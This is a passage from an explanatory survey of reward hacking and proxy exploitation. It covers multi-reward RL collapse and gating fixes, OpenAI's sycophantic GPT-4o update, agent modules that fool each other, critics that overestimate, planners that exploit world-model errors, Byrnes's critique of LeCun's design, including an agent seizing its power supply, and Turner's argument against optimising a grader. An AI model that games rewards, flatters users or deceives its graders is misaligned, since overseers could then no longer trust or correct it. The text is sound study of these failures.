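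The damage was greater when few or no correct answers could earn the auxiliary reward. In one test, the researchers rewarded programs that finished within 3 milliseconds, too fast for any correct program in the set. Qwen3-1.7B learned to write programs that exited immediately, and its pass@4 was 0.000, compared with 0.325 after training on correctness alone. In another test, they simulated a faulty grader that rewarded negative answers, although the correct answer was negative in only about 5% of the problems. Qwen3-4B then gave negative answers almost every time, and its pass@4 was 0.041.

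Li and colleagues also adapted Moskovitz and colleagues' constrained method to the brevity task, where it scored 0.222. This is evidence against relying on learned multipliers alone, but the method depends on well-chosen targets, so an adaptation does not fully test it.

The auxiliary rewards in these experiments were artificial and easy to earn. A limit of 200 tokens is strict for a model that averages 310 tokens per answer when trained only on correctness. The results show that adding up rewards can cause a collapse in models of up to 30 billion parameters, but they do not show how often this happens in commercial training.

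### Why a smaller weight may not protect the main reward

Li and colleagues accept that whether the auxiliary reward's takeover counts as hacking depends on the true objective. If the designers really valued the two rewards equally, the auxiliary-favouring action would be the better one, and the takeover would be a success. When the true objective is a weighted sum, Li and colleagues count the takeover as hacking only if ρ times the main reward's true weight exceeds the auxiliary reward's true weight. In the example, ρ and the main reward's true weight are both 0.9, so their product is 0.81, well above the auxiliary reward's 0.1. A sceptic could still say that the designers chose the wrong weights for training, and the natural remedy would be to use the true ones.

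Giving brevity a small weight works in the example but can fail on harder prompts, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards. If a group of eight wrong answers contains two short ones and six long ones, a brevity weight of 0.5 gives the short answers an advantage of 1.73 and the long ones −0.58. A weight of 0.001 gives the same advantages. The weight matters only in groups with at least one correct answer, and a policy that solves a problem 5% of the time will produce no correct answer in about two thirds of its groups of eight.

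Li and colleagues calculated how small the auxiliary weight must be for the main reward to win when no answer can earn both rewards. If ρ is at least 0.75, any auxiliary weight below the main weight works. If ρ is 0.5, the auxiliary weight must be less than about 52% or 29% of the main weight, depending on the starting policy. If ρ is 0.2 or less, the action favoured by the auxiliary reward won at every ratio they tried, down to one in a thousand. Training sets mix easy and hard problems, so no single weight is safe for every problem.

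The training runs showed the same sensitivity. Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 protected Qwen3-4B from the faulty grader, with a pass@4 of 0.616, but Qwen3-1.7B collapsed to 0.040 with the same weights. Across auxiliary weights from 0.1 to 0.5, lower weights delayed the smaller model's collapse but did not prevent it.

Dr. GRPO, a variant that omits the division, preserves the weights' meaning. In the model, it favours the main task when the ratio of auxiliary to main weight is below ρ. Designers would still need a different weight for each level of difficulty.

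### Giving auxiliary credit only for correct answers

Li and colleagues' alternative, trust-anchored gating, multiplies the auxiliary credit by the main reward. With one auxiliary reward, the formula is

training reward = main × (1 + λ × auxiliary) / (1 + λ)

where λ sets how much the auxiliary reward matters among correct answers. The table compares this rule, with λ = 1, with three others.

| Outcome | Equal weights | Weights 0.9 and 0.1 | Lower of the two | Gate |
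|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Auxiliary reward only | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Main reward only | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the worked example, the gate cuts the average reward of the auxiliary-favouring action from 0.55 to 0.10 and leaves that of the main-favouring action at 0.505. A short wrong answer now gets the lowest possible reward, so it can never have a positive advantage, however GRPO rescales the group's rewards. Li and colleagues prove that training then converges to the main-favouring action from any starting policy and for any positive λ, if ρ is above 0 and η is below 1.

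Like the gate, the rule that takes the lower of the two rewards gives no credit for short wrong answers, but its pass@4 on the brevity task was only 0.219. It also gives no credit for long correct answers, which the gate does reward. In the model, both actions then earn η on average, so the reward doesn't favour the main action.

With the gate, Qwen3-4B's answers were 44% shorter than with the correctness reward alone, but its pass@4 was about 5 percentage points lower. With the faulty grader, the gate's pass@4 was 0.632, almost the same as the 0.634 for the correctness reward alone. The model also wrote slightly faster programs, with no loss of accuracy, when the researchers rewarded a realistic running time.

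The gate needs a main reward. Designers usually know which one that is, but Li and colleagues also propose a way to find it. They train a separate copy of the model on each reward for 300 steps, then measure each copy's KL divergence per token from the original model. They choose the reward that causes the least drift as the main one, on the theory that an easily exploited reward pulls the policy towards strange behaviour. This method picked correctness in every mathematics and programming test, where the auxiliary reward caused 2.8 to 23 times as much drift.

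Small drift can have other causes. A reward for something the model already does, such as replying in complete sentences, would hardly move the policy, so the procedure could choose it over correctness. Li and colleagues acknowledge that low drift does not guarantee agreement with the true objective. Their proofs also cover only rewards of 0 or 1, and the method assumes that exactly one reward should take priority. If that reward is flawed, the gate does not stop the policy from exploiting its flaws.

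Yuan, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Priority-Preserving Advantage Aggregation for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization*, object that a gate also discards useful information. If two answers are wrong but one is concise and the other rambles, the gate scores both as 0. Their method, PAPO, first computes a separate advantage for each reward. If the two have the same sign, it adds them. If they conflict, the combined advantage is approximately

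main advantage × (1 − tanh(α × |auxiliary advantage| / |main advantage|))

where α is the auxiliary weight and tanh is a function that rises from 0 towards 1. Suppose α is 1, and an answer has a main advantage of −0.5 and an auxiliary advantage of 1.5. Adding them would give +1, so training would make a wrong answer more common. PAPO gives about −0.002. The auxiliary reward can shrink the main advantage almost to zero, but can't reverse its sign.

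Yuan, Diao and colleagues report an average accuracy of 59.9% for PAPO on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 51.0% for ordinary GRPO and 53.4% for Qwen3-8B before this training. Some of these benchmarks are small. The 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, has 30 problems, and PAPO's lead on it is seven problems.

### Weights that follow the weakest reward

A gate fixes the priority in advance, whereas Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) change the weights during training. Their paper, *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, starts from a run in which Qwen3-4B learned mathematics with equally weighted rewards for accuracy, format and length. Between steps 35 and 40, the total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The format and length rewards together must therefore have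 risen from 1.187 to 1.883, out of a possible 2.

If correctness, brevity and tidiness each earn one point, a wrong answer that is short and tidy scores 2, while a correct answer that is long and untidy scores 1. Once most of the answers in a group are short, tidy and wrong, few correct ones remain for training to reinforce. If all eight answers in a group have the same total, their advantages are all zero, so the group doesn't affect which answers become more common.

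Yuan, Fan and colleagues' method increases a reward's weight when its average lags behind the others, when it varies a lot, or when it has stopped improving. Suppose accuracy averages 0.2, while format and length each average 0.9. If we ignore variation and progress, their formula gives accuracy a weight of about 2.45 and the other two about 0.27 each. A correct answer that earns nothing for format or length then scores about 2.45, while a wrong answer with full marks for both scores about 0.55.

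Averaged over three mathematics benchmarks, accuracy was 55.9% for the untrained model, 37.5% after training with equal weights and 60.7% with the adaptive method. However, compliance with the format fell from 94% to 70% with the adaptive method, and the plain average of the three scores was higher with equal weights (75.4 against 66.8). Whether the adaptive method improved the model therefore depends on how much the designers value accuracy.

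The problem also appeared in answers that cite sources. On ELI5, a set of questions that call for long explanations, training Llama-3.1-8B with equal reward weights raised its citation score from 39 to 72 but lowered its correctness score from 22 to 15. Adaptive weights raised the citation score to 77 and the correctness score to 65. On open-ended requests, rewards for helpfulness, correctness and coherence tended to rise together. Equal weights worked well there, and adaptive weights added less than one point on average.

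By default, the method has no information about which reward matters most. It gives more weight to whichever one lags, even if it lags because it is faulty. Li and colleagues' reward for negative answers started close to zero, so an adaptive method might have increased its weight. Designers can build a preference for the main reward into the method, but they then have to make part of the choice that the method was meant to automate. Yuan, Fan and colleagues also point out that the method does not check whether the rewards are valid.

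### Normalising each reward separately

Another proposal changes how GRPO turns rewards into advantages. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) point out in *GDPO* that GRPO loses information when it normalises only the total reward. Suppose a group has two answers, each given two rewards of 0 or 1. If the answers' totals are 0 and 1, GRPO gives them advantages of −0.71 and 0.71, using the sample standard deviation. If the totals are 0 and 2, it gives the same advantages, although the better answer earned both rewards instead of one.

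GDPO normalises each reward within the group and then adds the results. With total rewards of 0 and 2, the advantages become −1.41 and 1.41. Finally, GDPO rescales the advantages across the training batch so that they don't grow as designers add more rewards.

Liu and colleagues trained three models to solve mathematics problems in under 4,000 tokens. All three were more accurate on AIME problems when trained with GDPO than with GRPO. DeepSeek-R1-7B scored 55.4% before this training, 53.1% after GDPO and 50.2% after GRPO. The length reward therefore reduced its accuracy somewhat under both methods, but also cut the share of overlong answers from 86% to about 2% or less.

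They then tried to give correctness more priority. Lowering the length reward's weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed the share of overlong answers, and only a weight of 0.25 had a clear effect. Next, they gave the length reward only to correct answers. This raised GDPO's accuracy on AIME to 57.7%, above the untrained model's, with 12% of answers overlong. For rewards of 0 or 1, their total reward is main × (1 + auxiliary), exactly twice Li and colleagues' gate with λ = 1. GRPO's normalisation removes the factor of two, so the two rules are equivalent in training. Nine months later, Li and colleagues added the proof and the procedure for choosing the main reward.

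### Where the results conflict

These papers broadly agree that lowering a fixed weight is an unreliable way to protect the main reward, but they disagree about whether normalising each reward separately helps. *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) adds a comparison on programming tasks with seven component rewards. Li and colleagues tested MO-GRPO, which normalises each reward separately, as GDPO does, but without GDPO's final rescaling across the batch.

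| Source | Test | Total normalised | Rewards normalised separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | AIME, DeepSeek-R1-7B | 50.2% | 53.1% |
| Yuan, Fan and colleagues | Three mathematics benchmarks, Qwen3-4B | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Yuan, Diao and colleagues | Six mathematics benchmarks, Qwen3-8B | 51.0% | 50.9% |
| Hu and colleagues | Four programming benchmarks, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 47.3% | 48.9% |
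| Li and colleagues | Mathematics with a 200-token limit, Qwen3-4B (pass@4) | 22.0% | 21.7% |

Hu and colleagues also tested three smaller models, and the two methods were within about 0.2 points of each other on all of them.

Normalising each reward separately can favour a bad answer, because it magnifies rewards that few answers in a group earn. Suppose six of eight answers are long and correct, one is short and wrong, and one is long and wrong. If correctness and brevity have equal weights, normalising the total gives the short wrong answer the same advantage as the correct ones, 0.38. Normalising the rewards separately gives the short answer 2.65 for brevity and −1.73 for correctness, a total of 0.91. Each correct answer gets 0.58 for correctness and −0.38 for brevity, a total of 0.20.

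This effect weakens when correct answers are also often short, because short answers are then no longer rare. In Li and colleagues' calculations with groups of eight and ρ = 0.9, separate normalisation leads to a takeover if η is below about 0.18. Above that level, a policy that starts mostly on the main task stays there. This may explain why the method helped under Liu and colleagues' 4,000-token limit, which leaves room for most correct answers, and failed under a 200-token limit. It does not explain why Yuan, Diao and colleagues found no benefit with a limit of 8,000 tokens. They also describe GDPO as a gating method, so their baseline may not match the others.

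When rewards conflict, GRPO's normalisation of the total also amplifies differences in total reward. Hu and colleagues point out that the variance of a total includes the covariances between its parts. Suppose two rewards each have a variance of 1. If they are perfectly correlated, their total has a standard deviation of 2. If their correlation is −0.5, the standard deviation is 1. Dividing by this smaller number makes the advantage twice as large for the same difference in total reward. Hu and colleagues' method instead divides by a figure based on correlations, which stops a reward with a large numerical range from dominating the calculation.

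The other disagreement is about whether changing the weights during training is enough. Yuan, Fan and colleagues report that a fixed bias towards accuracy, with weights of 1.5, 0.75 and 0.75, raised accuracy only to 45.9%, compared with 60.7% for adaptive weights. This supports adaptation over a single fixed choice. Li and colleagues argue for a gate because, in a group with no correct answers, any positive weight on brevity favours the short answers, even if the weight changes from step to step. Adaptive weights might still prevent such groups from becoming common. The two papers use different tasks and models, so comparing their figures cannot show which approach is better.

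Practical experience with combining rewards is mixed. The guide *What Broke & Why* (2026) follows a chapter on the collapse of a linear reward with one on rewards that depend on correctness. Another chapter describes a case where training collapsed with a single score but not with several rewards.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known commercial case is the GPT-4o update described earlier, which made the model agree excessively with users, a behaviour OpenAI called sycophancy. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone, including better use of memory, fresher data and the reward based on users' clicks. OpenAI believed that together these changes "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

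OpenAI called this an early assessment. It did not publish the reward weights or the results of removing one change at a time, so outsiders can't tell how much of the shift came from the new reward. Unlike in Li and colleagues' model, the added reward was itself a flawed measure. OpenAI acknowledged that user feedback can favour agreeable answers, so rewarding it might have encouraged flattery even without a competing reward. A simple gate would have been hard to apply because ordinary conversation has no equivalent of a correct final answer.

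OpenAI's checks did not stop the release. Its standard evaluations looked good, but none of the evaluations used to approve a launch measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small share of users, people seemed to like it. OpenAI includes thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback in such tests, so the test probably relied partly on the same signal that the update had trained the model to increase. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results and completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it had seen enough problems to change the model's instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

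## Modules inside one agent that work against each other

When one module produces the numbers that determine another module's score, the second can raise its score in ways that make the first perform worse.

In *Embedded Agency*, Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant use the term subsystem alignment for keeping an agent's parts from working against each other. In their example, an agent has a belief module, whose sub-objective is accurate beliefs, and an action module, which chooses what the agent does and uses those beliefs to track its own success. If the action module becomes much more capable than the belief module, it may score best by fooling the belief module.

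A hypothetical cleaning robot has a belief module that uses camera images to rate the dirt on the floor from 0 to 10, and an action module that scores better as the rating falls. An hour of scrubbing would lower the rating from 10 to 3, but pointing the camera at a clean wall would lower it to 0 in a second. The floor would still be dirty, even though the belief module's rating would be reasonable given the image and the action module would have a perfect score.

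The argument has four premises:

1. The action module's score depends on the belief module's estimate, and only through it on the world.
2. Some actions change the estimate without changing the thing it estimates.
3. At least one of these actions improves the score more than any honest action does.
4. The search or training behind the action module is strong enough to find such an action.

If all four hold, the action module will choose an action that misleads the belief module.

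Whether the search is strong enough depends partly on how good the belief module is. Demski and Garrabrant therefore want designs that still work when one module becomes much more powerful than another, a property they call robustness to relative scale. Generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces fake images and another is trained to tell them from real ones, lack this property because training can fail if either network becomes too strong.

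Strengthening the belief module can also cause problems. If the belief module of a medical system could order treatments, it would learn most from those with uncertain effects, even if the patient needed different ones.

### Whether the modules need goals

Demski and Garrabrant admit that treating the two modules as agents with goals is not very realistic. Some early readers objected that an agent need not pursue a subgoal without limit. A person writing an article, for example, tries to write it well, but within an evening and by familiar methods. Designers can likewise give a module a time limit or a narrow range of outputs. A module that only chooses which products a shop displays can do little harm, however capable it is.

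But the argument holds even without goals, as long as some process reinforces whatever raises the score. Ordinary training would reinforce the camera trick if the robot ever found it. Narrow outputs are a real defence because they remove the harmful options, though they also limit what the module can be used for.

Another objection is that the belief module should observe the agent's actions. If its input showed that the camera had turned towards the wall, its rating would stay at 10. This prevents the simplest tricks, but only where the belief module correctly predicts what an action does. Suppose it predicts the effects of 999 possible actions correctly, but wrongly predicts that a glossy spray removes dirt. An action module that picks the action with the lowest predicted rating may well choose the spray, for the same reason that best-of-n sampling selects outputs that a reward model overrates.

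The part of the argument that survives these objections is that when one module searches hard for options that another module rates highly, it will tend to find options whose ratings are too high.

Designers divide a task to give each module a smaller problem, and giving every module the whole goal to avoid conflict would undo that. A house-building agent needs a module that designs stairs to suit the house, without a second complete house-builder inside it. Demski and Garrabrant think the conflict may be manageable when people design the modules entirely. They worry more about training that searches through many possible programs, because it may produce one that optimises for something nobody chose.

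### An actor and its critic

Many reinforcement-learning systems for robots have two modules that work against each other, an actor and a critic. The actor is the policy, and the critic is a value model that rates individual actions. Training fits the critic to the rewards the agent receives and adjusts the actor towards actions that the critic rates highly.

Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, prove that this arrangement tends to inflate the critic's estimates. They compare two small updates to the same actor. One follows the critic and produces a "critic-led" actor. The other follows the true value, which is unknown in practice, and produces an "ideal" actor. On average,

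critic's estimate for the critic-led actor ≥ critic's estimate for the ideal actor ≥ true value of the ideal actor ≥ true value of the critic-led actor

The outer inequalities hold because each small update goes in the best direction by its own measure. The middle one is the assumption that the critic does not underestimate the ideal actor. Under that assumption, the critic's estimate for the actor it has trained is at least as high as that actor's true value, and usually higher.

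These errors compound because the critic learns partly from its own estimates. Its target for an action is the immediate reward plus its estimate for the next step, multiplied by a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose the discount factor is 0.99 and every update leaves the estimate 0.1 above its target. If the critic starts out accurate, the excess is 0.1 after one round of updates and 0.1 + 0.99 × 0.1 = 0.199 after two. It reaches about 6.3 after 100 rounds and approaches

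0.1 / (1 − 0.99) = 10

If the agent earns a reward of 1 at every step, the true value is 100 and the critic's estimate ends near 110. With a discount factor of 0.9, the excess would be only 1.

The critic's errors do harm when they differ between actions. If the critic overrates one bad action more than the others, the actor chooses it more often, and the critic then also overrates the situations that lead to it. Overrating every action by 10 would do no harm, because the actor only compares actions with one another.

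Fujimoto and colleagues also tested how much this depends on the two modules learning together. In Hopper, a simulation of a one-legged robot, they compared critics trained with and without targets from slowly updated copies of the networks. The estimates stabilised in every version when the actor stayed fixed, but when the actor was learning from the critic, they diverged unless the copies changed slowly.

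### Getting a second estimate

The standard corrections use a second critic. Suppose two actions are both worth 0, and each critic's estimate of each action is equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low, independently of the others. The higher of one critic's two estimates is 1 three quarters of the time and −1 otherwise, so it averages 0.5. If one critic chooses the action and the other values it, the average is 0, the true value. If the system instead uses the lower of the two critics' values for the chosen action, the result is 1 three eighths of the time and −1 otherwise, so it averages −0.25.

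*Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) applied separate choice and valuation of actions to neural networks that play Atari games. These systems have no separate actor, since the agent takes the action with the highest estimated value. The method, Double DQN, uses an older copy of the network as the second critic. It reduced overestimation and produced better policies.

However, an older copy shares many of the network's errors. Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) found in *Deep Double Q-learning* that Double DQN still overestimated in 56 of 57 Atari games. When they trained two critics on different samples of the agent's experience, overestimation fell in 42 games and the overall score was 31% higher.

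Reducing overestimation did not always improve play. The two critics in that version shared most of their network. With fully separate networks, overestimation fell further and often became underestimation, but the improvement over Double DQN was only 23%. Also giving each network its own store of experience lowered the estimates again and made the agent play much worse.

Fujimoto and colleagues found that Double DQN's correction helped little in actor-critic systems, because the actor changes slowly and the copy stays too similar to the original. Their method, TD3, uses the lower of two critics' estimates. It also updates the actor once for every two critic updates, so the critics' errors can shrink between actor updates. The table shows the average return on four simulated robots with and without taking the lower estimate.

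| Robot | TD3 without the rule | Full TD3 |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 9,793 | 9,533 |
| Hopper | 1,837 | 3,305 |
| Walker2d | 2,579 | 4,565 |
| Ant | 850 | 4,185 |

The rule made a large difference on three robots but no useful difference on the fourth. Its drawback is underestimation, which *Parameter-free Reduction of the Estimation Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) set out to reduce. Fujimoto and colleagues prefer underestimation to overestimation because the actor avoids actions with low estimates, so those estimates tend not to spread. The actor may also avoid some good actions for the same reason.

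### A planner and its world model

Some agents plan instead, using a world model to predict the results of actions and a planner to search for the sequence of actions with the best predicted result. In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) measured what happens as this search runs longer.

Tian and colleagues ran their main test with a published world model, DINO-WM, on a task called Wall, in which an agent must pass through a door between two rooms. The planner draws 300 action sequences and keeps the 30 whose predicted endings are closest to a picture of the goal. It then draws the next 300 from a distribution fitted to those 30, and repeats this 30 times. The researchers carried out the current plan after every round, on 148 problems. The success rate peaked at 56% after 11 rounds and fell to 39% after 30. With 60 rounds, it was 28%. Meanwhile, the predicted distance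 from the goal kept shrinking.

The final plan failed on 52% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. Tian and colleagues ran the same test on 13 combinations of world model, task and planner. In seven of them, the final plan failed on between 14% and 68% of such problems, and in the other six it failed on at most 8%.

The world model's predictions were little help in identifying failed plans. On Wall, the predicted distance from the goal distinguished failed plans from successful ones about as well as chance. This is expected, because the planner had already selected every plan for being predicted to end near the goal.

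Tian and colleagues traced the failures on Wall to an error in the training data. The agent moved two units per unit of action in the images but only one in the recorded positions. The model underestimated movement by half, although its usual test score looked normal, and the planner exploited this by choosing actions that were too large. Retraining on corrected positions raised success to 82%.

They also found a remedy that leaves the world model unchanged. A small extra network takes two successive predicted states and infers the total action needed to get from one to the other. The planner then penalises plans whose actions do not match the inferred ones. This raised success on Wall from 39% to 76% and added at most 3.1% to planning time in the main tests. It did not significantly improve the planners that were already sound, and in one case success fell from 67% to 52%.

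Replanning after acting also helps. The standard Wall procedure stops each search after 10 rounds and lets the agent replan. Under this procedure, success was already 88% after the second plan, and the extra network added one percentage point. On Cube, a robot-arm task, replanning left more room for improvement, and the network raised success from 70% to 81%.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* shows why better prediction alone may not remove the problem. It extends the idea of hackable rewards to world models, calling a model exploitable if it ranks one policy above another when the reverse is true in reality. Over the set of all policies, the result is the same as for rewards: an imperfect model is unexploitable only if it ranks every policy correctly, or if the model or reality gives them all the same value. Restricting the agent to a finite set of policies doesn't guarantee a useful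 unexploitable model, although it usually does guarantee a useful unhackable reward function.

The paper also gives an upper limit on the size of these reversals. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the model misplaces at most one thousandth of the probability when it predicts the next state. With a discount factor of 0.9, the model cannot rate one policy more than about 0.09 points above another that is actually better by more than that amount, on a scale that runs to 10. With 0.99, the limit is about 9 points on a scale that runs to 100. Looking ten times as far ahead therefore makes the limit ten times as large relative to the scale. Real errors may be much smaller.

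### Modules trained for different things

A module can work badly for another that relies on it, even when nothing searches for its errors. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) point out in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* that engineers train a world model to predict the next state but use it to choose actions. They call this gap "objective mismatch".

To show how far prediction accuracy and reward can diverge, they took a world model for balancing a pole on a moving cart and altered its last layer, about 1% of its parameters. The planner's reward fell from 176 to 98, while the model's prediction score improved slightly. This was a deliberate attack, so it doesn't show how often training produces such a model. They also trained 3,400 models on two tasks. Better prediction scores went with higher reward when the test data came from expert performances, but showed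 no clear relationship with reward when the data covered the whole range of states.

Lambert and colleagues tried giving more weight to prediction errors near the best course of action, which helped when data was scarce but requires knowing that course in advance. *Mismatched No More* (Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2021) instead derives a single objective for the world model and the policy. Improving either one raises a guaranteed minimum for the expected return. An algorithm loosely based on this objective matched earlier methods and did better on some tasks that need a lot of exploration. The survey *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) cautions that the relationship between model accuracy and performance is complicated, and cites work in which further gains in accuracy improved performance less and less.

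*The Alignment Ceiling* (Lambert and Calandra, 2023) extended the idea to language models trained on human preferences. The mismatch is between the reward model, the policy, and the evaluation, which relies on benchmarks or comparisons from outside the training. Each part can score well on its own measure while the finished model performs poorly. One example in the paper is a Llama 2 chat model that refused to explain how to "kill" a Linux process, which means stopping a program.

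Mismatches can arise between any two of the reward model, the policy and the evaluation. The policy may over-optimise the reward model, and engineers may make this worse by favouring training runs in which the reward rises smoothly. The reward model may not match the evaluation if the comparisons it was trained on do not represent what users will ask for. Reward models typically agree with only 60–75% of the human choices held back for testing, and it is unclear how much of the rest is due to disagreement among people. A mismatch is easiest to see between the policy and the evaluation, for example when training damages an ability that the reward does not measure.

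Direct preference optimisation addresses only the link between reward model and policy. It leaves the choice of comparisons and the evaluation as uncertain as before, and engineers can no longer study the reward model separately. Lambert and Calandra argue a position and report no new experiments. Their framework is most useful for finding the source of a failure, because a reward model fitted to the wrong comparisons needs different data, whereas a policy that exploits rare errors can fail even when the comparisons were well chosen.

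### LeCun's fixed cost and Byrnes's critique

The computer scientist Yann LeCun proposed a more ambitious modular agent in a 2022 position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. A world model predicts the results of possible actions, and the agent searches for actions with a low cost. An "intrinsic cost" module measures immediate discomfort, such as damage or a low battery. It could also assign a low cost to exploring or being near happy people. A trainable critic predicts future intrinsic cost. Designers make the intrinsic cost module permanently unchangeable so that learning cannot alter the agent's basic drives.

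Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, argues that the proposal leaves the hardest part unsolved, because nobody knows what to put in the fixed module. Some of the suggested drives could bring the agent into conflict with people. An agent driven to avoid a low battery has a reason to secure its own power supply if people might refuse to recharge it. Leaving out that drive would not remove the risk, because control over its situation helps an agent with almost any aim.

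LeCun's paper gives little detail on how to build the social drives, so Byrnes sketches a possible method. People label video frames according to whether humans nearby are happy, in pain or praising the robot. Engineers train a network on the labels, freeze it and put it in the cost module. The frozen network must score situations unlike any that people labelled, and the critic must predict those scores for plans unlike any the agent has tried. Because the agent searches for low cost, it tends to find plans that exploit errors in both. Byrnes imagines it making films of happy people and adjusting the textures until the frozen network gives an absurdly good score.

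Freezing the module would stop the agent from rewriting its drives but not from exploiting them, just as a secure points counter would not have kept the boat out of the lagoon. Byrnes acknowledges that the labelling scheme is a guess at what LeCun had in mind, so the flaws in this scheme do not rule out a better one.

LeCun has argued elsewhere that intelligence does not by itself create a drive to dominate. That doesn't answer Byrnes, whose argument depends on control being useful for satisfying other drives. *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* responds more directly by suggesting architectural changes that might meet the objections. It recommends this exercise even to people who don't expect the design to work, as practice in finding faults in alignment proposals written by AI.

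Tian and colleagues provide some evidence about the planning half of the design. They tested several world models, including LeWM, which LeCun co-authored. With the standard planner, the final plan failed on 16% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved in the Cube task, and on 47% in the Reacher task. These results show that search can exploit a world model's errors, but the tasks were small and the cost was just the distance from a goal, so they don't test a cost module for kindness.

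### Turner's argument against optimising a grader

Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, argued more generally in 2022 against designs in which an actor optimises a grader's output. If the actor's aim is a high evaluation, a plan that fools the grader achieves that aim completely. The grader must therefore be right about every plan the actor might find, including very strange ones, and this gets harder as the actor becomes more capable.

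Turner contrasts this with an agent that values the outcome itself. Someone who wants a friend to be happy doesn't search for the plan that would most strongly convince them that the friend is happy, because they can foresee that this search would lead them to deceive themselves, which wouldn't help the friend. On this view, designers may use a grader's scores during training, but should not produce an agent that aims at the scores. The contrastive tests of o3 described earlier measured something close to this difference.

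One possible reply uses a distinction that *Embedded Agency* credits to Daniel Dewey. An agent that tries to get a high future output from a grader has a reason to seize control of the grader. An agent that uses its current grader to score the predicted results of its plans does not, because that grader would give a low score to a plan for tampering with it. This deals with tampering but not with plans whose results the current grader misjudges. The planner in the Wall task could not tamper with its cost function, but it found worse plans when it searched for longer.

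A defender of graders could also say that every agent needs some way to compare plans, so an agent with its own values has a grader inside it. That seems right, but agents can still differ in how hard they search for plans that score well. On Wall, stopping the search after 11 rounds instead of 30 gave better plans with the same model.

The most practical reply is that the grader can be updated. An actor that moves towards an overrated action will usually try it, and the lower-than-predicted reward then corrects the critic. A planner can sometimes recover in a similar way by replanning. Both depend on mistakes showing up in the feedback and on the agent surviving them. Turner's argument is therefore strongest where a capable actor searches for plans that a fixed grader rates highly and a single bad plan could do lasting harm. It is weaker as a general objection to systems with an actor and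 a grader, since many of them work well. Turner's alternative also still needs a training method that reliably produces the right values.

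## Gaps that open between modules with different priorities

The previous section mostly covered systems in which one module supplied the numbers used to judge another. Modules can also work side by side, each responsible for its own part of a problem. In such a system, "exploitable gap" can refer to any of three faults: an outsider may exploit a disagreement between modules, the system's own optimiser may exploit it, or a requirement may get lost because no module is responsible for it. In the third case, perhaps nobody benefits.

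### Two prices for one event

Suppose one module of a forecasting system gives a claim an 84% chance of being true, and another gives its negation an 89% chance. A system that trusts both numbers will pay 0.84 for a ticket that pays 1 if the claim is true, and 0.89 for a ticket that pays 1 if it is false. Exactly one ticket will pay, so the system spends 1.73 to receive 1, and the seller gains 0.73 without knowing anything about the claim. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a Dutch book.

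The two numbers came from the language models Claude and Llama. Kotawala (2026), in *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent*, lists them as the worst of 1,876 cases. The experiment used four models and sets of linked questions, such as a claim and its negation, or a list of outcomes of which exactly one would happen. Each model answered every question eight times. Kotawala averaged each model's answers and adjusted them so that its probabilities were consistent with one another. For each question, the system then used the answer of a randomly chosen model. Any inconsistency in the final set therefore came from combining the models.

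Kotawala measures the inconsistency as the straight-line distance from the system's probabilities to the nearest consistent set, and proves that for the kinds of question in the experiment

sure loss per unit stake ≤ √m × distance

where m is the number of linked questions. In the worst case, the nearest consistent pair is 0.475 and 0.525. Each number has to move by 0.365, so the distance is about 0.52, and multiplying by √2 gives 0.73, exactly the loss in the example. Across all 1,876 cases, the bound averaged 0.137.

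Some inconsistency appeared in 94% of the lists of rival outcomes, 66% of the claims paired with their negations, 43% of the sets containing "A or B" and 33% of those containing "A and B". These percentages include even tiny gaps. Kotawala sorted 1,770 of the cases by distance. Half had a distance of 0.004 or less, and correcting these brought no measurable benefit. The top quarter had distances above 0.154.

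A stronger panel that included Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 had smaller gaps, with the average distance falling from 0.118 to 0.072, but 98% of the lists of rival outcomes were still inconsistent. When four runs of a single model replaced the four models, between 22% and 60% of the average distance remained, so differences between models explain only part of it.

The rest seems to come from answering questions in isolation. In a separate test, Kotawala asked four models about one sector each, requesting the probability that it would produce the largest flotation of an American AI start-up in 2026. The models weren't told that the four sectors covered every possible outcome, and their probabilities added up to 2.50 instead of 1. In tests of this kind, showing models the full list of outcomes cut the average distance from 0.235 to 0.090, but giving them web search results did not help.

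Kotawala's own remedy is to replace the system's probabilities with the nearest consistent set, which takes about a millisecond and no further model calls. The designer must state how the questions are linked, and the method doesn't show which module was right. Kotawala calls it the only intervention that removed the inconsistency in every case. However, in another of the paper's tests, a reasoning model that could query the specialists repeatedly before submitting an answer also produced no inconsistent sets in 200 attempts, but it used nearly seven calls per outcome.

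The harm from inconsistent probabilities depends on how the system uses them. When a bettor divided a stake in proportion to the probabilities, making them consistent first raised the geometric mean payoff by about 18%. Under two stricter betting rules that already correct inconsistent probabilities, the gain was 0.6%, indistinguishable from zero. An outsider can profit from the inconsistency only by trading at the system's prices. A research tool that prints two inconsistent percentages misleads its readers but offers no such trade.

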